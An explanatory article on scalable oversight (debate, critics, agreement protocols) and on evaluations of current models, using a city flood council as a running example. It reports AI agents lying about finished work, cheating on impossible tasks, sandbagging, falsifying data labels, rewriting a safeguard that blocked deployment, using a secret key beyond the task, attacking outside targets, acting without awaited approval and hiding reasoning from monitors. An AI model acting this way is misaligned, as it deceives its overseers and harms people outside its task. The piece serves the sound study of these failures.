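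The same reader pointed out that a critic that may agree with the proposer is more like another grader than an opponent, and the researchers accepted this. Their result supports asking for an independent review, but it doesn't test the contest that Irving and colleagues described, in which one side must lose.

### Rebuttals

The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later statements, the judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found that one round of debate did as well as three.

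This result is a problem for the theory of debate, which relies on many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. But the tasks in these experiments may explain it. An input that breaks a program refutes it completely, so the proposer has no useful reply. Objections to a flood plan are rarely that conclusive. In the earlier flood debate, "the fields will fill too early" was a good objection until the other AI mentioned the sluice, and a council that stopped after the first criticism would have rejected a sound plan.

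Later statements could also matter more if developers trained the AIs on debate results. Elasky and colleagues measured only how well a judge labels answers, so their experiment can't show what either AI would learn.

### Selecting harder against a weak judge

Training an AI on a judge's verdicts puts much more pressure on the judge than a single debate does. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n selection as a cheap substitute for such training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best of up to 20 solutions and the critic picked the most damaging of ten critiques.

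The researchers measured whether the selected *solution* was right. A judge can make many mistakes and still steer the AI towards better answers, as long as its scores favour the right ones on average. The main experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet often got wrong. They included programming tasks, grid puzzles of an older and easier kind than ARC-AGI-2, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

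Without a critic, the results on programming and proofs matched what the calculation about ten answers predicts. As the proposer chose from more solutions, the judge's approval rose while the share of right solutions fell. On the puzzles, the third kind of task, approval also rose, but the share of right solutions rose too, by about 20 percentage points. Selection using the same weak judge can therefore improve accuracy on one kind of task and reduce it on another.

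Adding a critic undid much of the damage. The judge approved fewer solutions on programming and proofs, and those it approved were more often right. At the highest levels of selection, some of the curves began to bend downwards again, which may mean that the proposer was starting to find solutions that got past the critic too. Letting the proposer reply improved results further on programming and puzzles but made them worse on proofs. On proofs, letting the proposer reason at greater length also worked better than adding a debate, so a critic may not be the better use of a council's money.

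### Does a fiercer critic help?

Picking the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. This seems surprising, since the theory of debate assumes that both sides improve together. One published example suggests a possible reason.

The proposer had guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, concluded each time that the formula happened to be right, and insisted that it must be wrong anyway. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. According to a stronger critique, the true average for a star with two arms of length one was 4 steps, but the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate then fell to zero.

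The formula does fail in that case, but the true average is 5. The first step reaches one tip and the second returns to the centre. From there, each attempt has an even chance of reaching the other tip in one step, and a failed attempt takes two steps, so reaching the other tip takes 3 more steps on average. The judge therefore reached the right verdict because of a wrong calculation. A precise number persuaded it where vague doubts had not, and a critic chosen for how much it lowers the judge's estimate could learn to supply precise numbers whether or not they are right.

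On another programming question, even the best of ten critiques did not include an input that broke the faulty program, and choosing the most damaging critique made results worse. Choosing this way helped on five of the ten programming questions, mostly those where a strong critic could work out a counterexample and a weak one couldn't.

Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that training critics helps. The experiment used too few questions to detect a small benefit, and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter. The critics also had no chance to think before they wrote. They sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them by then. The instructions forbade them to concede that a solution was right, which must have added to the false objections.

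A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved results a great deal, while picking the harshest critique added very little except on programming tasks with replies. Averaging reduces the effect of a critic's lucky or unlucky wording, much as Roger hoped training would average out a judge's noise. The council could ask for ten separate reviews of a flood plan and count how many mention the same fault, though this wouldn't catch a fault that all ten miss.

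### Working towards agreement

An opponent whose job is to persuade may win with a misleading argument. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two AIs to settle their differences instead. Each starts with its own answer to a question. They look for the *crux*, the premise or step they disagree on, and examine the evidence on it. After each round, either may switch to the other's answer. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

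Jiang and colleagues analyse cases where the two AIs start with different answers, one of them right. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with ordinary debate, in which neither AI may switch answers. Choosing between the two answers at random would be right 50% of the time, so ordinary debate gave these judges almost no help.

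Most of the improvement in accuracy can come from the AIs rather than the judge. Suppose the AIs end up agreeing on the right answer 60% of the time, agreeing on the wrong one 20% of the time, and disagreeing the other 20%. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on and otherwise tosses a coin will be right 70% of the time (60% plus half of 20%) without contributing any insight.

That is welcome if the AIs are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. They say that debate and their method are about equally vulnerable to a dishonest model, but only debate rewards one AI for exposing the other's lie. Without that reward, an AI that favours movable flood gates could persuade its partner, and the judge would see only a reasonable conversation that ended in agreement.

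Neither method starts unless the AIs disagree. If both would leave buy-outs off the list, they have no crux to find.

### Free-form answers with an answer key

The experiments differ in how much freedom the AI had, but in all of them a person or a program already had the right answer.

| Experiment | What the AI could submit | How the researchers marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | One of two given answers | Answer key |
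| Recchia and colleagues | One of two given answers | Answer key checked by experts |
| Jiang and colleagues | An answer from a fixed set | Answer key |
| Elasky and colleagues | Any program or grid | Tests for programs, hidden solutions for grids |
| Arcadia Alignment | Any program, grid or formal proof | Tests, hidden solutions and a proof checker |

The first three effectively use given lists of answers. The last two let the AI compose its answer, which is an advance because the AI could submit a faulty program that nobody had anticipated. But these answers are not open-ended in the way that a list of flood measures is. A program either passes its tests or fails, while a list of flood measures can be mostly good and still neglect the town downstream.

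Saunders and colleagues studied critiques of summaries. Summaries are closer to open-ended answers, since a book can have many good ones, but a critic can still compare a summary with the book. Kirgis and colleagues ran an experiment with an AI reviewer that had no answer key, but the reviewer never had to recognise a good paper.

Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help on open-ended tasks by turning one vague judgement into several smaller claims. For example, they suggest that a critic could point out to the judge a hidden assumption about cause and effect in a scientific proposal. They say they have not tested this idea. In the flood debate, an engineer could use the gauge records to check the claim that "the river will top the bank six hours before the peak". "The city should not ask farmers to carry this risk" may be the better objection, but no record can settle it, so the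 council would again have to judge which AI sounds more convincing.

They also advise developers to measure whether a critic beats the judge before relying on it. That requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong, which developers don't have for a hard-to-check task. Engineers could build a partial set by planting faults in sound flood plans, then counting how many the critic finds and how many of those the council believes. Leaving some plans untouched would show how often the critic invents a fault. The test would cover bad figures and missing measures that the engineers know about, but they can't plant a fault that no engineer has thought of.

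## What current models do when asked for options

A council that can't rely on its own judgement, or on a critic's, depends on how good the AI's proposals are to begin with. Developers and outside testers measure some aspects of that quality. Much of their testing involves coding and office work, where they can check what a model did, so applying the results to proposed flood measures takes some inference.

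### Lying under pressure

A test of honesty has to establish what the model believes, not only whether it is right. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), testers first give the model a *pressure prompt*, which gives it a reason to lie about some fact. They then ask about the same fact three times without the pressure. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief the model shows without it, they count the answer as a lie. They put evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no belief in a separate category, and they score accuracy separately.

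Suppose an AI tells the council three times that its levee would fail in a once-in-50-years flood. If the same AI writes in a brochure for the levee's builder that the levee would hold, it is lying. An AI that says in both settings that the levee would hold is honest but wrong.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six categories, which contain over 1,500 examples. Some test whether the model invents statistics or sticks to a falsehood it has already told. In another category, a developer's hidden instructions give the model certain facts and encourage it to misrepresent them to the user. A pump manufacturer that paid for the council's AI adviser could write such instructions, for instance to hide that its pumps failed in another city. Testers don't need to ask what the model believes in these cases, because they gave it the facts.

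Many of the leading models of early 2025 lied under this kind of pressure. More recent models may do better. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also found Opus 4.7 less inclined to flatter users than its earlier models and its competitors' models. These are Anthropic's results for its own product.

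A test like MASK doesn't measure omissions well. It compares an AI's statements with its beliefs, and an AI that leaves buy-outs off its list has made no statement about them to compare. The AI could therefore get a perfect score and still give the council a list that omits the best option.

### Claiming to have finished

Sometimes no option meets every requirement. Suppose the council asks for a plan that protects every house from a once-in-a-century flood, costs under $1 million and demolishes nothing. If no such plan exists, the AI should say so, but a model trained to complete tasks may write a plan anyway. Testers create the same situation by giving models programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

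Bowkis and colleagues set the 45% cheating rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 4.7 beside a 29% figure for GPT-5.5 that measures something different. The second figure comes from GPT-5.5's system card, the report on safety testing that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI reports there that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and in 29% of samples the model lied about having completed it. A model can cheat and admit it, or make an honest attempt and then lie about the result, so these two figures can't show which model is more honest.

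On Apollo's impossible task, GPT-5.5 lied more often than GPT-5.4, which lied in 7% of samples, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which lied in 10%. Apollo found no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour, which suggests that the problem was specific to the impossible task and not a general habit of deceiving people.

Telling a model not to cheat can make a large difference. With that instruction, Opus 4.7's cheating rate fell from 45% to 12.5%. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 fell only from 45% to 37.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview's fell from 37.5% to 20%, as *Reward Hacking* reports. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model; if so, Opus 4.6 cheated only three fewer times with the instruction. The instruction doesn't always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it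 (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). A council can still easily add that "no plan meets these conditions" is an acceptable answer.

Newer models seem to make fewer false claims, at least on their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to bring out dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra when both models reasoned for as long as they could. The misrepresentations included claims to have finished actions or run checks when the model had not.

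Another of these tests comes close to measuring omission. OpenAI gave the models questions that would normally require a web search, but the search tool didn't work. OpenAI counted how often the final answer didn't mention the broken tool. Sol's rate was ten times Astra's. A council would want to know if its AI had listed flood grants from memory without being able to check whether they still existed.

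Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July, reports no new concerning properties of this kind compared with Anthropic's other models. This judgement summarises many tests, and a council can't tell from it how often the model would invent a plan.

### Steps nobody authorised

AI systems often act as *agents*, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task. A council may approve an agent's proposal because it looks safe, and the agent may then do something the council never approved. OpenAI addresses this by training its models on worked examples of how to apply its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave. It also gives its agents a "confirmation policy" that lists when they must stop and get the user's approval, such as before making some purchases or sending some messages.

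The Astra card reports several tests of whether models respect such limits. OpenAI ran the first four rows of this table without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from a supervising model | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
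| Caused harm in office work, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Caused harm in office work, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The planted target was a response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. OpenAI's training penalised cheating in general but didn't include planted targets like this one. On its launch page, OpenAI reports 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, so the rate probably depends on the settings, but Astra's improvement is large either way.

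The office tests covered mistakes such as leaking data and buying things without permission. The written confirmation policy helped Sol much more than Astra, reducing unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It made almost no difference to how often Astra leaked data (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it). These tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions by design, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work.

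To estimate what happens in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Sol and Astra each redo the last part of every task, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's (about one in 1,600) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to and probably not expect.

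In one of the flagged runs, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. In another, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra rewrote the safeguard. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. An AI with that habit might open farmers' tax records to find out which of them would be willing to flood their fields.

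The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose results the card includes, found much more troubling behaviour. It simulated hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though Astra could not reach any real system. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the challenge. It wrote malicious code for them, created fake identities, and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust.

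Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. Ruling it out more explicitly cut the number to 2 of 500, a reduction by a factor of about 30. But people can prohibit only what they think of, and a list of options has the same weakness.

Having people approve each step protects the council only if the AI waits for a person to answer, and AISI's results also show that Astra did not always wait. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of the cases AISI examined. In 27%, it went ahead although it had received only automated messages, and in some of these its reasoning shows that it had recognised the messages as automated.

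OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in AISI's own test, Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out these simulated attacks. Both results can be correct. Astra may have learned to leave a tempting target alone when it is close to the task, but not to stay away from the rest of the internet. It is also a more capable hacker than Sol, so it may complete attacks that Sol would abandon. A council that read only OpenAI's table would get too favourable a picture of Astra.

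### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

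Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but would use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it is hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

A council wants some of that persistence. If the first three flood measures are too expensive, the AI should keep looking for a fourth. But training a model never to give up may also teach it to ignore a refusal or to claim success when it has failed. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than Sol and more restrained on most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI doesn't yet know what went wrong in the later version.

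Progress has not been steady, either. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. GPT-6 Astra then improved on the company's own measures, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra. A council that has tested one version of an AI adviser should test it again after every update.

Neither problem would be visible in a list of options. OpenAI found them by comparing the model's reports with records of what it had done, and a council that asks only for ideas has no such records.

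### How alike the options are

An AI's answer may be honest and safe but too narrow. If every model gives roughly the same five flood measures, the council gains little by asking several of them.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that this is a general problem. In its best-known example, many models were asked to "Write a metaphor involving time", and their answers supposedly fell into just two groups. It warns that such sameness threatens human creativity in the long run, and argues that developers will have to fix it in training.

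Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*. They labelled each metaphor by what it compares time to. Neither these labels nor several statistical methods supported the claim that the metaphors fall into two groups.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the standard of comparison in *Artificial Hivemind*, which measures how alike the answers to one prompt are by comparing them with answers to unrelated prompts. Two pages about flooding will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, because both mention rivers, rain and levees, even if they recommend different measures. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sameness comes from answering the same question, although some of it remains unexplained. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

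Labelling is the part of their method that is useful to a council. Software that compares wording may rate two lists as very different when one recommends "managed retreat from the riverbank" and the other "buying out the nearest houses", but an engineer would label both as buy-outs. She could collect lists from several models, label every item and count the distinct measures.

Asking the same model repeatedly may also help. Suppose it mentions buy-outs in 5% of its answers. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 mentions them is

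1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If another company's model also mentions buy-outs 5% of the time, 20 answers from that model are no more likely to include one than 20 further answers from the first. If neither model ever mentions buy-outs, asking them repeatedly won't help.

Changing the request may be easier than retraining the model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably makes models' answers more varied, which contradicts the claim that only new training can do so. The council could ask for measures that work in different ways, or show the AI its first list and ask what is missing. But adding impractical measures, such as moving the city, would make the list more varied without giving the council anything it could use.

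### Checking answers against an expert list

To check whether an answer is complete, testers need a list of what it should contain. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, takes roughly this approach, marking free-form answers against a *rubric*, a list of points that earn or lose marks. In its Astra card, OpenAI reports scores of 51.8 out of 100 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra.

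A rubric has an obvious loophole, because a longer answer has more chances to include each point. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost

(3,185 − 2,000) / 500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5

points from an original score of 68.2. GPT-5.5 wrote about 600 characters more per answer and lost over five points. The same problem would arise with flood plans. An AI that listed 60 measures might include everything the engineers wanted, but the council could easily overlook buy-outs in 47th place.

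These scores reflect more than completeness, since a rubric can also penalise mistakes. Still, they suggest that models miss much of what a demanding marker looks for, even in a field where the relevant knowledge has been published.

The comparison is rougher for research ideas. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents started from much the same hypotheses as the experts, but this doesn't show that an AI will find the option experts reach after a month of work. Most of the errors in the answer keys that Chen and colleagues studied were omissions, which is less encouraging.

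Engineers could run a similar test on flood measures. Several of them would each write a list independently, then combine the lists and compare the AI's list with the result. They should also compare each engineer's list with the others'. If a typical engineer names 12 of 20 worthwhile measures and the AI names 14, the AI's list is incomplete but still better than the one the council would otherwise have had.

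### Ignorance or concealment

When an option is missing, the council can ask about it directly. If the AI then describes buy-outs in detail and estimates their cost, it knew about them. But it may not have hidden them on purpose, because a model, like an engineer, can fail to mention something it knows. The test works only for options that somebody on the council has already thought of.

Testers can better tell why a model leaves something out when they control what it knows. A model with a broken search tool has evidence that it couldn't search, so lack of information doesn't explain why it fails to mention this. The same is true of a model that hides facts given in its instructions.

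Researchers can also change what is at stake and see whether the errors change. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Apollo found that Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. At its earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Explaining the consequences of errors should not eliminate those caused by a lack of knowledge, although it might eliminate careless ones. Carelessness fits less well with Astra's answers to some follow-up questions, where it repeated its false claims to a person or held back corrections.

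The most direct way to look for a motive is to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the AI writes "the council won't like buy-outs, so leave them out", the motive is clear without an experiment. But this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra can also do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning led it to write less, and it sometimes escaped detection as a result.

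Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo found that 41.1% of Astra's samples mentioned the possibility of a test, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same level of reasoning. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

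Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, is the closest parallel to withholding a good option, because in both cases the judge sees a weaker answer than the AI could have given. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on Apollo's sandbagging test, even though the instructions gave it a reason to stay below 50%. In 52% of the samples, however, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that this might be a test.

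Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra is already doing poor work on safety tasks it dislikes. That is one researcher's suspicion, and AISI found no sabotage when it tested Astra as an assistant in simulated AI safety research.
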